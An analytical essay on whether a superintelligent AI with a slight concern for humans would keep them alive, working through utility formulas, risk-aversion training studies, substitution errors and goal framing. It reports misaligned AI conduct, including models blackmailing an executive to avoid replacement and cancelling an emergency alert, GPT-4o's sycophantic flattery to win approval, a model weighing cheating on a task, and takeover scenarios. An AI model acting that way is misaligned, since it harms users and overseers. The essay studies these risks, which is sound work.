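In 2024, Yudkowsky replied to people who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He pointed out that Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, won't send you $77 just because he is rich. The Earth gets the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of Arnault's fortune.

Yudkowsky also doesn't think humans could buy the sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. He replies that this result assumes both parties continue to exist. After cars arrived, people sent horses to glue factories because a horse's work wasn't always worth the price of its hay. Humans would have to produce more of what a superintelligence values with $77 of sunlight than the superintelligence could, and he sees no reason to expect that.

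All this is a good answer to an argument from size alone, but it doesn't answer Christiano's. Yudkowsky allows that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and says that almost everything depends on that condition. He also says that 800 billion watts would keep everyone's body running, if something wanted to do that. So he and Christiano roughly agree on how much energy it would take to keep humans alive. But Christiano thinks an AI may well want to use it that way, and Yudkowsky thinks that an AI trained by anything like present methods almost certainly won't.

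Yudkowsky also explains why he expects an AI to seek all the sunlight instead of stopping at a moderate amount. Developers want systems that solve hard problems, and training for that rewards tenacity. If the resulting goal is a messy combination of a hundred parts, probably at least one part can always be satisfied slightly better with slightly more energy. That seems plausible, but the AI might still leave people their small share, depending on how that part combines with the other ninety-nine.

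### The shape of the goal

Suppose an AI divides its resources between humans, who get a share $h$, and everything else it wants, which gets $1-h$. It puts a weight $w$ on the human part of its goal and $1-w$ on the rest. If both parts are linear, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much, the AI maximizes

$$w h + (1-w)(1-h).$$

If an AI puts weight $w$ on humans and $1-w$ on paperclips, each unit of resources it gives to humans adds $w$ to its utility but loses the $1-w$ it would have gained from paperclips. When $w$ is below one half, the AI therefore gives humans nothing. For example, an AI that cared 49% about people and 51% about paperclips would turn everything into paperclips.

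With diminishing returns, as with a natural logarithm, the first units are worth more than later ones. If both parts are logarithmic, the AI maximizes $w\ln h + (1-w)\ln(1-h)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $h=w$. If only the human part is logarithmic, the condition is $w/h = 1-w$, so $h=w/(1-w)$.

| Value of resources for humans | Value of resources for the rest | Human share if $w < 1/2$ | Share at $w = 10^{-12}$ |
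|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | $w$ | a trillionth |
| Logarithmic | Linear | $w/(1-w)$ | a trillionth |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the mixture Yudkowsky describes, in which more resources always satisfy one part of the AI's goal further. The AI devotes nearly everything to that part, but it leaves humans a trillionth of the resources because it values giving them that first small amount more than any other use of it.

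What a "weight" means depends on the units, though. The table measures everything as a share of a fixed total. If the AI in the third row values paperclips by their number, it gives humans a fixed amount, which doesn't increase when the AI expands from one star to a galaxy. In the second row, the amount humans get grows as the AI expands.

The logarithm is also generous. It makes giving humans nothing infinitely bad, and real goals may not be like that. A milder version replaces $\ln h$ with $\ln(1+h/m)$, where $m$ sets the scale at which returns begin to diminish. If the rest of the goal is linear, the AI then gives humans

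$$h=\frac{w}{1-w}-m$$

when this is positive, and nothing otherwise. Suppose $m$ is the Earth's share of sunlight, $4.5\times10^{-10}$. At a weight of a billionth, humans get slightly more than the sunlight they have now. At a trillionth, they get nothing. But if $m$ is the far smaller amount that keeps eight billion bodies running, the same trillionth of concern gets them almost a full trillionth of the Sun. Whether "a trillionth" is enough therefore depends a great deal on what the AI's first scrap of help is worth to it.

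A small weight is more likely to be enough for a goal of keeping existing people alive, because once eight billion people are safe and fed, more galaxies add very little. With a goal of creating as many happy people as possible, more resources always help. Its value is therefore closer to linear in resources, and an AI that gave it a small weight could easily devote nothing to it.

### Training an AI to be satisfied with less

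An agent with diminishing returns to resources is also cautious about gambling with them. It may prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. MacAskill and the philosopher Elliott Thornley propose that developers train this attitude into AIs on purpose. Their essay for the research organization Forethought, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), recommends aiming for a utility function of the form

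$$u(x)=1-e^{-\alpha x},$$

where $x$ is the AI's wealth in dollars. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never exceeds 1. With $\alpha=0.01$, it is already 99% satisfied at about $460.

Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and a 51% chance that humans will pay it as promised if it cooperates. It prefers to cooperate if

$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5,$$

which a payment of $394 satisfies. Spread over time, that is a wage of about ten cents a day. An AI that maximized its expected resources would want half the universe. Even with an $\alpha$ ten thousand times smaller, a payment of about $3.94 million would do. But the bargain works only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, so it offers no protection against an AI that is almost sure to win.

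The proposal concerns money and computing power and doesn't require the AI to care about humans, but it would make a small concern for them have more effect. Under the formula above, once the AI has $5,000, its next dollar is worth about $10^{-22}$ as much as its first. If the AI has any direct concern for people, even a trillionth, its desire for more money would barely compete with that concern. However, the AI might want more power to protect the $5,000.

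Diminishing returns are more dangerous when they apply to human welfare itself. Utility then falls faster as outcomes get worse, so a small chance of torture can outweigh everything else. Forethought warns that an AI that cared only about human welfare in this way might drive humanity extinct to remove a tiny risk of an even worse fate. Forethought therefore advises developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximizing welfare, unless rules and instructions constrain the AI.

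MacAskill and Thornley are cautiously optimistic that developers can train an AI to be risk-averse, because it is easy to check whether the AI picked the right gamble, and many degrees of risk aversion would do. They also think the AI would keep this trait on reflection, because it still maximizes expected utility consistently, so nobody can exploit its choices in the usual ways. This partially answers Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI content with "good enough" might build a successor that isn't. The AI they describe has no reason to want such a successor for the riches it could bring, because it hardly values riches. But developers can't train the AI on a real opportunity to take over the world, so they have to hope that what it learns from small bets carries over.

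Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over to much higher ones. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously at low stakes, then offered it gambles up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, the model picked the safe "cooperate" option 2% of the time at astronomical stakes. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70%, and a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%. The generalization is remarkable, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it isn't consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. Even with the more effective method, the model didn't pick the safe option about 30% of the time, which makes it hard to rely on if a single failure could be disastrous.

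In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models caution by describing the trait instead of drilling it. They wrote a short first-person character sketch, which included a preference for modest, reliable pay over risky gains. A copy of the model that had the sketch in its instructions then taught a copy that did not. In the two Google Gemma models, the caution transferred strongly to choices about computing time, but more weakly to choices about saving lives and about money for another user. So training an AI to be modest in its own demands may have less effect on how it handles human lives.

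Dhoot and colleagues also found that, as a side effect, all four models they trained became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. They measured this with a questionnaire, which is far removed from an AI deciding whether to dismantle a planet. If the same impatience did appear in that decision, the AI would be more averse to waiting a month to spare the Earth, and a tiny concern for humans would be less likely to outweigh the delay.

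Current commercial models already have some of this caution. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more averse to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that four frontier models become more cautious as the stakes grow. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid risk at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at the lowest stakes and gave up about 8% at $10 million.

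That is in the right direction but far short of what the proposal needs. Offered an even chance of $20 million or nothing, an agent with the weaker of the two utility functions above would accept a guaranteed $690,000 or so instead, giving up 93% of the expected value. A model that gives up 15% behaves much more like an AI that would want a large part of the universe before agreeing to cooperate.

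### How a small concern can still fail

Christiano objects only to the claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would simply use them for their atoms. He does not conclude that people would be safe under an AI that cared about them a little. He puts the probability that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, and says a takeover should be strongly avoided even if it didn't.

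Some of the deaths he has in mind would happen during the takeover. An AI that would spare people once it was in control might first have to win a war against them, and a trillionth of concern would restrain it very little in a war it might lose. Rapid industrialization could kill people even without a war. Factories that double in number every few months would soon fill the air with heat and waste, and moving them off the planet first would take time. In another of his scenarios, several AIs each care a little but fail to coordinate. Each might prefer that they all leave the Earth alone, yet see no point in holding back while the others strip it.

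His list of dangers includes AIs that don't care ten times as much about getting ten times as much (he first called such preferences "scope-sensitive", then corrected this to "scope-insensitive"). This resembles the contentment that Forethought wants to train, but modest demands protect people only if the AI can meet them without using what people live on. The argument that an AI would give up very little by sparing the Earth assumes that it wants the galaxies, compared with which the Earth is almost nothing. An AI that wanted only one very large computer, finished by next summer, would have no use for other galaxies. The Earth's crust would be its nearest supply of silicon, so sparing the Earth could mean giving up a good part of everything it wanted.

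Christiano also says that keeping humans alive might take a surprising amount of resources, and that the AI might have other preferences about humans, such as spite, that outweigh its slight kindness. Soares doubts that an AI that cared about weaker creatures would care about what humans would recognize as their own good.

A weak concern for humans might also disappear before the AI can act on it. In a later discussion of the exchange, one commenter expected AIs to compete for resources and build successors, with the designs that seize the most resources spreading fastest. If kindness takes only a trillionth of an AI's resources, it slows the AI's growth by only a trillionth, and the pressure against it is negligible. Losing a month at the start of the race is a much larger disadvantage. The commenter noted that a patient AI could compete as hard as the others and act on its own values once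 the race was over. That might work for an AI that wants paperclips, which can be made later, but people have to be kept alive during the race.

### What models do with human lives

Researchers have begun to measure how language models trade lives against other things. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility function to the answers. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied a considerably higher utility for people in some countries than in others, and some models' choices ranked AIs above some humans. But because a model has to pick one outcome even when it has no preference between two lives, a slight habit in how it picks can look like a moral ranking.

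Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how models from several developers acted when given control of a fictional company's email. Some blackmailed an executive who was about to have them replaced. In a deliberately extreme version, many cancelled an emergency alert and left him to die. Anthropic stressed that the situations were contrived and gave the models few other ways to achieve their goals.

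None of these results gives a value for $w$. The emergency-alert test set one man's life against something the model had strong reasons to want in the story, and many humans have failed similar tests without being indifferent to life in general. Christiano's argument is about the opposite case, in which an AI gives up almost nothing by saving everyone. A better test would keep the life fixed and reduce what the model must sacrifice to save it, from its whole assignment to an hour's delay to a single extra line of code, and record when the model first chooses to save the life. Current models would probably give up far more than a trillionth of what they wanted in such a test. But they would be choosing as assistants that developers have trained to please people, and they would not have galaxies to gain.

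## Caring about the wrong thing: substitutes, edited humans and granted wishes

A trillionth of an AI's resources might keep everyone alive if the AI used it on people. But an AI with a mistaken concept of people, or of helping them, could use it on something similar instead. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against confusing two kinds of AI. One has the full set of human values at a very low weight, and would help humans once it had satisfied its stronger desires. The other has desires that only partly match human values, and might never do anything people would recognize as good for them, however many resources it had.

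### When something else scores higher

Suppose an AI spends $H$ on humans and $S$ on a substitute, such as simulated characters who are more cheerful than real people. Its concept of a person covers both, but spending on the substitute satisfies it slightly better:

$$u=\ln(1.0\,H+1.2\,S).$$

Each unit the AI moves from humans to the substitute raises the sum in the brackets by 0.2, so it moves all of them. With a budget of 100, it gets $\ln 100\approx4.61$ by spending everything on humans and $\ln 120\approx4.79$ by spending everything on the substitute. Humans would get nothing even from a budget of a trillion, because each unit adds more to the sum when spent on the substitute, however large the budget.

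Logarithmic value protects a small concern for humans only if the logarithm applies to humans separately. Here it applies to humans and substitutes together, so once the AI has a galaxy of cheerful characters, adding a human would be slightly worse than adding another character.

If the AI valued humans and the substitute separately, with utility $\ln H+\ln S$, it would spend half its budget on each. If it cared 1.2 times as much about the substitute, humans would still get $1/2.2$ of the budget, or about 45%.

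Real goals could fall between these extremes. Economists use a number they call the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, for how readily a buyer swaps one good for another. In a standard family of utility functions, an AI that puts $k$ times as much weight on the substitute as on humans divides its budget so that

$$\frac{S}{H}=k^{\sigma}.$$

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Human share, $k=1.2$ | Human share, $k=10$ |
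|---|---|---|
| 1 (valued separately) | 45% | 9% |
| 10 | 14% | 0.1 billionths |
| 100 | 12 billionths | effectively nothing |
| Infinite (interchangeable) | 0 | 0 |

The Earth now gets about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output. If the AI were dividing up that output, a substitute with a weight of 1.2 would leave humans with far more than this even at an elasticity of 100. With a weight of 10, humans would get less than this at an elasticity of only 10. So humans lose nearly everything only if the AI treats the substitute as almost perfectly interchangeable with them or values it far more. But much smaller losses matter if the budget is tiny to begin with. If humans got 14% of a trillionth of the Sun's output, each person would have less than 7 kilowatts, which isn't enough to grow their food under lamps.

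How interchangeable humans are depends on whether the AI's goal is about a kind of thing or about particular individuals. If the AI wants there to be curious, happy beings, it has no reason to devote resources to existing humans when other beings fit that description better. One commenter on the 2023 exchange between Soares and Christiano expected this to happen, because an AI that gave some consideration to human-like things would take an idealized human as its model and might find that current humans fell short. For a language model, the ideal might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text, although the commenter called that example very speculative.

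A goal about particular individuals is harder to satisfy with substitutes than a goal about a kind of thing. Few parents would exchange their child for a better-behaved one. Cheerful simulated characters don't count towards the goal of keeping existing humans alive, because that goal is about eight billion particular people. But an AI could achieve the goal of keeping humanity alive with new humans who were easier to look after, because any humans would count.

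Even a goal of keeping particular people alive depends on what the AI counts as the same person. If it thinks people survive any sufficiently gradual change, it can slowly turn the existing eight billion into something it prefers without counting any of them as dead.

Caring about individuals also doesn't necessarily mean wanting more of them to exist. Another commenter on the exchange wished chickens well and would have spent much of their own money to end factory farming, but wouldn't have minded a future without chickens. An AI with this attitude toward humans might look after everyone now alive but see no reason to let them have children.

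### What it takes to help someone

Soares made the substitution argument in the comments on his post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He first granted Christiano that if an AI cared enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", there was a decent chance that people alive today would have an enjoyable future.

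Soares objected that there are many ways to satisfy preferences, and most of them aren't what we would choose. An AI might grant people's wishes, for example, but only the most careful and conscientious people would use their wishes in ways that left them alive and well. He also asked what such an AI would do with a baby, and whether satisfying the baby's preferences would include letting it grow up. The AI could go by what people say they want, what their behaviour reveals, or what they would want after much more thought. Soares accepted that it could work out which of these we would favour, but doubted that it would care about that one in particular.

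He also questioned Christiano's main evidence, that humans care a little about weaker creatures. Soares said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilization would likewise teach it about friendship instead of fulfilling its desires. He argued that an agent can easily fail to spend even a trillionth of its resources on something if there is a similar option it prefers. In the formula above, the fish as they are would be $H$ and the fish with friends would be $S$.

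Christiano replied that ordinary people don't help this way, because they try something else if the creatures they are trying to help strongly dislike it. He allowed that some utilitarians who hadn't reflected might "help" people in a way most people would consider as bad as murder. But he thought most people who wanted to help others would consult them first, learn that they didn't want to be murdered, and not murder them. He therefore thought it misleading to say that avoiding murder takes a precise and very rare form of care.

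This is a good reply about survival, because an AI doesn't need the right theory of preferences to notice that people object to being killed. What people say, how they behave and what they would want on reflection may differ on drugs, religion or whether to have another child, but for nearly everyone all three include not being killed. Another commenter similarly argued that almost any measure of human desires ought to pick up the wish not to die. An AI could therefore be wrong in many ways about what people want and still protect their lives.

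Soares answered that he worried less about help that people dislike than about help that leads them, through steps they endorse, to somewhere they would have rejected at the beginning. Human preferences aren't very consistent, so this might happen with nobody checking the result against what people first wanted. He compared it to giving teenagers great power before they have any wisdom, since some of them would commit themselves permanently to whatever philosophy they happened to hold.

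Suppose a shy man asks an AI to make him more confident. The confident man finds guilt tiresome and asks the AI to remove it. Without guilt, he no longer sees a reason to keep in touch with his family, so he asks to forget them. Each version of him is pleased with the last change and asks for the next one. The shy man would have been horrified, but by then he isn't there to object. An AI that always asks first and stops when people say no would still make all of these changes.

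Christiano thought Soares was now answering a different question. He was asking whether an attempt to help creatures about as coherent as humans would end in something those creatures considered as bad as death. He wasn't claiming that an AI would correctly work out anyone's extrapolated volition. He imagined a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One of its members hopes that humans, who gain nothing by killing them and seem to care a tiny bit, will let them get on with their lives using a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is sure that humans will have strong opinions about how the weaker species' society should look, and will transform it in a way about as bad as murder. Christiano clearly found the first more reasonable. He said that respecting people's preferences usually involves respecting their autonomy and what they want in the situation at hand, and that neither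 requires extrapolated volition.

A third participant asked Soares why the worst case wouldn't be leaving the aliens alone. Anyone worried about ruining them can decline to give them power. This works well against the shy man's problem, since an AI that never granted wishes couldn't lead anyone astray with them. But leaving people alone doesn't protect them from each other. Another commenter described strict non-intervention as a first rough version of pseudokindness, in which the AI treats people and their surroundings as a closed system and lets it run. The commenter noted that such a system can still go badly wrong by itself, as with the danger from AI, which arose inside the system.

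Earlier in the exchange, Soares had guessed that people would mostly end up dead, although he wasn't sure he would put more than 90% on it. He later put rough numbers on Christiano's argument from the human example. Since humans turned out to care about others in an intuitively reasonable way, one might start at about 50% that it will happen again. Arguments about how humans developed might reduce this to 10%, but shouldn't reduce it to 0.1%. Soares said the conversation was moving him somewhat towards the view that a random unfriendly AI would keep existing humans around and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought the argument plausibly supported at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, and didn't know where he would end up.

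One in a thousand is very little, and the update was towards bare survival, not towards conditions people would accept. But it shows where Soares and Christiano disagree. Soares thought Christiano saw the human way of caring about others as simple or natural, so that other minds might well arrive at it too. Soares could see that argument working for an AI that grants wishes within a budget, but was much more sceptical that it worked for one that does right by people in an "intuitively-reasonable" way.

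The commenter who expected AIs to prefer idealized humans doubted that any of these concepts would last. People once thought they owed something to the spirits that made their crops grow. Their descendants were no less considerate, but they stopped making offerings because they no longer believed in the spirits. A mind much more capable than ours might come to regard "what existing humans want" as a similar confusion. Christiano didn't believe that humans who thought for a long time would give up 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures, and suspected that most people would find the claim strange. The comparison also has an obvious weakness, since people stopped caring about spirits when they concluded that spirits didn't exist, and an AI is unlikely to conclude that humans don't exist.

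### Edited humans and granted wishes

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use human attitudes to nature to show how one desire can distort another. Many people want to preserve the natural world, but they also dislike suffering. If they had the technology, even conservationists might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agonizing deaths. They might at least alter the larvae that eat other animals alive so that they anaesthetize their victims. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably have other desires too, so it would probably want to change them in some ways.

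The comparison is uncomfortable, partly because the edits people propose for other creatures seem so reasonable. But people propose them mostly for the sake of the creatures that are suffering, and if an AI edited humans only for their own sake, much of the result would look like medicine. Edits that serve some other desire of the AI's, such as a wish for humans to be quieter or more predictable, are more worrying. Humans, unlike caterpillars, can also refuse. Soares and Christiano had been arguing about whether the AI would respect that refusal.

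The supplement then supposes, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want", and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on it. Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways this could go wrong:

- The AI grants any wish that fits within a small budget, and humanity is gone as soon as somebody wishes for its destruction.
- The AI governs people by the values of the 2020s, however badly these fit as humanity changes over tens of thousands of years.
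- The AI decides that all life forms count nearly equally as people, and builds a paradise for nematodes, which are tiny worms and the most numerous animals.
- To save matter, the AI scans everyone's brain into a simulated world and leaves them alone there, and the first people to master that world rule it until the stars die out.

They say these are not predictions. They expect that events would never start down this path and, if they did, would take a much stranger route. They use the list to show how many different things could count as caring about people a little.

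The cases have very different effects on people alive now. The first kills them, but it requires an AI that acts on one person's wish against the wishes of almost everyone else. An AI that wanted free people in general to get what they want would have good reason to refuse. In the second, most people now alive would live under values much like their own, and the main losers would be their distant descendants. That might be a terrible waste of the future, but many people would still accept it for themselves and their children. In the fourth, what happens to people alive now depends on whether a scanned brain is the same person, and then on who ends up in charge.

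The nematodes are a clearer threat to survival. Biologists estimate that the world's soils contain about $4\times10^{20}$ of them, or about 50 billion for every human. If an AI divided a billionth of the Sun's output equally among all of them and us, each animal would get about a milliwatt. A nematode could live easily on that, but a human body needs about 100 watts. The AI cares about people and has enough energy to keep every human alive a thousand times over, but it lets humans starve because it counts nematodes as people too.

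A list like this can't show how likely a good result is, though. Someone could write an equally long list of ways for a plane to crash. For flourishing, one missing feature may be enough to spoil the result, so many possible errors are a reason to expect failure. The chance of survival depends on what fraction of the possible errors kill people or make their lives unacceptable, which the supplement doesn't try to measure. It concludes from the cases that very few kinds of caring lead to a "wonderful future", which is a higher standard than survival. But Yudkowsky and Soares also make the stronger claim that even a small enclosure of happy humans looks like a narrow and unlikely outcome.

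Yudkowsky and Soares don't think developers would have to specify every human value correctly. They write that someone could in principle build an AI motivated to do what people mean, and that loading all human values is no harder than building such an AI. The AI would still need the right notion of "humanity" and of what those people are trying to do. They think this problem can be solved one day but is hopeless with present methods, in which developers train an AI and can't inspect the goals it acquires.

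### Human concepts from human text

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) gives a reason to expect that an AI's concepts will be closer to ours than the supplement suggests. Developers begin by training a language model on a vast amount of human writing, so the model has to learn early what people mean by words like "helpful", "harmless" and "honest". Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures who want sex and ice cream instead. But Carlsmith notes that evolution couldn't have given our ancestors a desire for genetic fitness, because no human had the concept until very recently. When developers train a model to be helpful, by contrast, the model probably already has the concept of helpfulness.

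The usual reply is that an AI can have a concept without being moved by it, which people who discuss AI risk summarize as "the genie knows but doesn't care." A con man, for example, can understand honesty very well without being honest. Carlsmith accepts the reply, and claims only that concepts a model learns so early are more likely to end up shaping what it wants. He also counts any motive made out of human-like concepts as "human-like", so an AI that wanted to maximize exactly what people mean by paperclips would qualify. His argument suggests that substitutes and edited humans are less likely, but it does little to show that an AI would care about people at all.

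Carlsmith also cites evidence from existing AI models. Researchers who look inside them often find representations that people can understand, although he admits that these may just be the ones researchers notice. Fairly basic training has also produced assistants that behave reasonably well, even in situations that differ somewhat from their training. He complains that many pessimists count every strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard but refuse to count the successes as evidence that it is easy. One commenter on his essay replied that an AI that only wanted reward would also behave well as long as it couldn't escape its developers' control. If so, the successes do little to distinguish a helpful AI from one that will turn on people when it can.

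Joe Carlsmith himself finds it plausible that the motives of today's models are quite alien. In a December 2025 talk, when he worked at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, he read out a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, which repeated fragments such as "disclaim marinade". He thought it reasonable to get an impression of an alien mind that might betray you, but said it was unclear what to make of it.

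Yudkowsky's view of the likely error has moved in this direction. In a recent comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says the book doesn't rely heavily on the thesis of his 2009 essay, because current technology is too poor for developers to come that close to human values. He now expects them to get some parts of an AI's goal "sorta right on the training distribution", but he also expects the outcomes that score highest under those parts to be very different from what anyone hoped. That concept error could affect a survival goal as easily as any other.

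How much harm a slightly wrong concept does depends partly on how the AI uses it. Carlsmith imagines two AIs that are both supposed to turn down chances to gain power by lying. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", which matched honesty in every case in training but differs from it in some others. The difference is dangerous only if it appears in a situation the AI meets and leads the AI to seize power there. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether some elaborate hypothetical counts as a lie and still trust each other in ordinary life.

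He makes a similar point about recognizing cats. A program can sort photographs well even if its concept of a cat is quite unlike a human's. In his talk, he mentioned that people can construct images of a gorilla that a classifier labels as a school bus, but classifiers are still reliable enough for many practical uses. As with Grace's faces, a program that searches for the most cat-like image possible needs a much better concept than one that sorts photographs.

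An AI could use its concept of a living person to check plans it makes for other purposes, or as the goal it plans for. Suppose the concept wrongly includes a few strange arrangements of cells in a dish. If the AI is planning a dam and uses the concept to reject any plan that drowns somebody, it will never have to consider those cells. If it looks for the way to keep eight billion living people in existence that uses the fewest resources, it may well grow the cells instead of keeping actual people alive.

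For the second kind of AI, Carlsmith mostly agrees with the pessimists. He grants, at least for the purposes of the essay, that the fragility argument holds for goals about long-term outcomes. He notes that a "nice" AI, which cares somewhat about how things go by other people's standards, would be an exception. But he sympathizes with the worry that niceness is also a narrow target, and that an AI optimizing hard for it would need almost exactly the right version. He hopes developers will build AIs that follow instructions safely, and will never have to trust one with the whole future.

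### Approval in place of benefit

Developers have already trained a widely used model towards a close substitute for what they wanted, at the expense of what they actually wanted. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its responses were aimed at pleasing users. They flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for instance for users' mental health.

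OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its answers. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the clicks are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But together with other changes, the new reward weakened the influence of the main one, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

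People usually give a thumbs-up to answers that benefit them, since they like correct and useful answers. But they sometimes approve of an answer that doesn't benefit them because it says what they would rather hear, such as that quitting their job tonight is a brave idea. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model may exploit quirks in the people judging it instead of improving its answers.

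If OpenAI added its rewards together, as is common, this case resembles the cheerful substitute because a gain in approval can make up for a loss in quality. Training then moves the model towards whichever is easier to increase. The comparison isn't exact, because the main reward still counted and the model remained useful for most purposes. OpenAI hadn't trained it anywhere near the point of maximum approval.

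*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how OpenAI missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, the tests it runs before a release, didn't detect it. OpenAI had asked its human testers to look at tone and style but hadn't told them to watch for sycophancy, and some said the model seemed slightly "off". But OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users react to different versions, and the users who got the new version liked it. That persuaded the company to go ahead. Users then complained that the model had become obsequious, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after releasing it.

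Both sides of the 2023 exchange can find support here. Christiano expected a helper to ask people what they think. OpenAI did ask, but the answers misled it because a click records what someone thinks of a single reply, moments after reading it. A user could approve of a hundred replies in a row and still be left worse off by the conversation as a whole, like the shy man who welcomed every change. This fits Soares's worry about people endorsing each step.

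But users quickly saw, without any theory of their extrapolated volition, that constant praise wasn't doing them any good, and their complaints were enough to get the update withdrawn. That is roughly how Christiano thinks ordinary helpers avoid disasters. In this case, though, the helper that responded was OpenAI, not the model, and OpenAI could restore the old version whenever it liked. A reward for approval would not have led the model to treat the complaints as a sign that approval was the wrong goal.

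OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and notes that even desirable qualities, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects. An AI far more powerful than GPT-4o that pursued thumbs-up clicks would have some reason to keep those people alive, since it would need them to click. It would also have a reason to make them easier to please. If it could get the same clicks from simulated users who approved of every answer, it would no longer need the real ones.

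## A minimum, a maximum or a prohibition: how the goal is stated

Even an AI with the right concept of a living person, and plenty of concern for people, can treat them badly because of what its goal tells it to do about them. A survival goal can take at least three forms:

- A minimum tells the AI to keep humanity's chance of survival above a set level, such as 99% over the next century.
- A maximum tells it to make survival as likely, or as long, as possible.
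- A prohibition tells it not to kill people.

Suppose an AI can bring about either of two societies. In the open one, people travel, argue and run their own laboratories, and humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving the century. In the confined one, the AI keeps everyone indoors under constant watch, and the chance is 99.99%. An AI whose goal is to maximize the chance of survival would choose the confined society. An AI that only has to keep the chance at 99% or above could choose either, and so could an AI that is only prohibited from killing people, since confining them doesn't kill them.

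The maximizer is right that confinement makes people more likely to survive. Confinement cuts the risk of extinction from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, which for eight billion people saves an expected 7.2 million lives. But the maximizer's goal gives no weight to anything people lose by living in confinement.

The maximizer also never finishes, because after reaching 99.99% it can try for 99.999%. An AI that has met its minimum has no reason to make human survival more likely, so it pursues its other goals. If one of those goals is to make paperclips, the open society leaves it 0.9 percentage points above the minimum, and it has a reason to use up that margin. It might build faster, dirtier factories until the risk of extinction reaches 1%. Expected deaths from extinction would rise from 8 million to 80 million, and the AI would still have met its survival goal.

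An AI can obey a prohibition on killing people from the start by doing nothing. If it does act, it may build factories whose waste heat ruins the harvest. Whether it has then "killed" the people who starve depends on whether the word covers deaths it foresaw but didn't aim at. The prohibition also doesn't require it to stop a pandemic it didn't cause.

The effect of a minimum depends on the period it covers as well as the percentage. If the risks stay the same from century to century, the open society has a 90.5% chance of lasting ten thousand years and the confined one has a 99.0% chance. Developers who required 99% over ten thousand years would therefore rule out the open society, even if they chose the long period only to be thorough.

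With the shorter period, the minimum leaves room for bad estimates. If the AI underrates the open society's safety by half a percentage point, its estimate is 99.4%, which still meets the minimum. The maximizer chooses between the societies based on a difference of 0.09 points, so the same mistake about only one of them could lead it to confine everyone for no gain in safety.

### Protection without limit

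In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots have a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over people's work, then forbid driving, using sharp tools and most other activities that could hurt someone. They alter the brains of anyone who is unhappy about this to make them content. The robots keep everyone alive but leave them with nothing to do.

Trying to repair the prohibition could easily produce the same result. To stop the AI from starving people with waste heat, developers might extend "kill" to cover any death the AI could have prevented. The AI would then have to stop people from climbing, because any fatal fall would break the rule, and the prohibition would have become a maximum. To avoid this, developers would have to define "kill" so that it covers deaths that are foreseeable side effects of the AI's own projects but not every death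 it fails to prevent. People disagree about where that line falls even when they are judging human actions.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe how designers who start with a ban on killing have to keep adding prohibitions. The designers first tell the AI not to kill anyone or cause deaths by accident. As the AI becomes more powerful, they also have to forbid it from imprisoning people, and then from reducing their happiness, liberty or free will.

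A strict prohibition would also permit almost nothing, because nearly everything an AI could do, even sending out a delivery van, carries some chance of killing someone. In practice, the designers would have to choose a permitted level of risk, just as they have to choose a number for the minimum.

### An AI that settles for enough

A satisficer is an agent that stops looking once it has found a good enough option. The blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an AI that wants an expected total of nine paperclips. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has made ten. An AI that wanted to be as sure as possible of having ten would keep counting them, because another count might make it slightly more certain.

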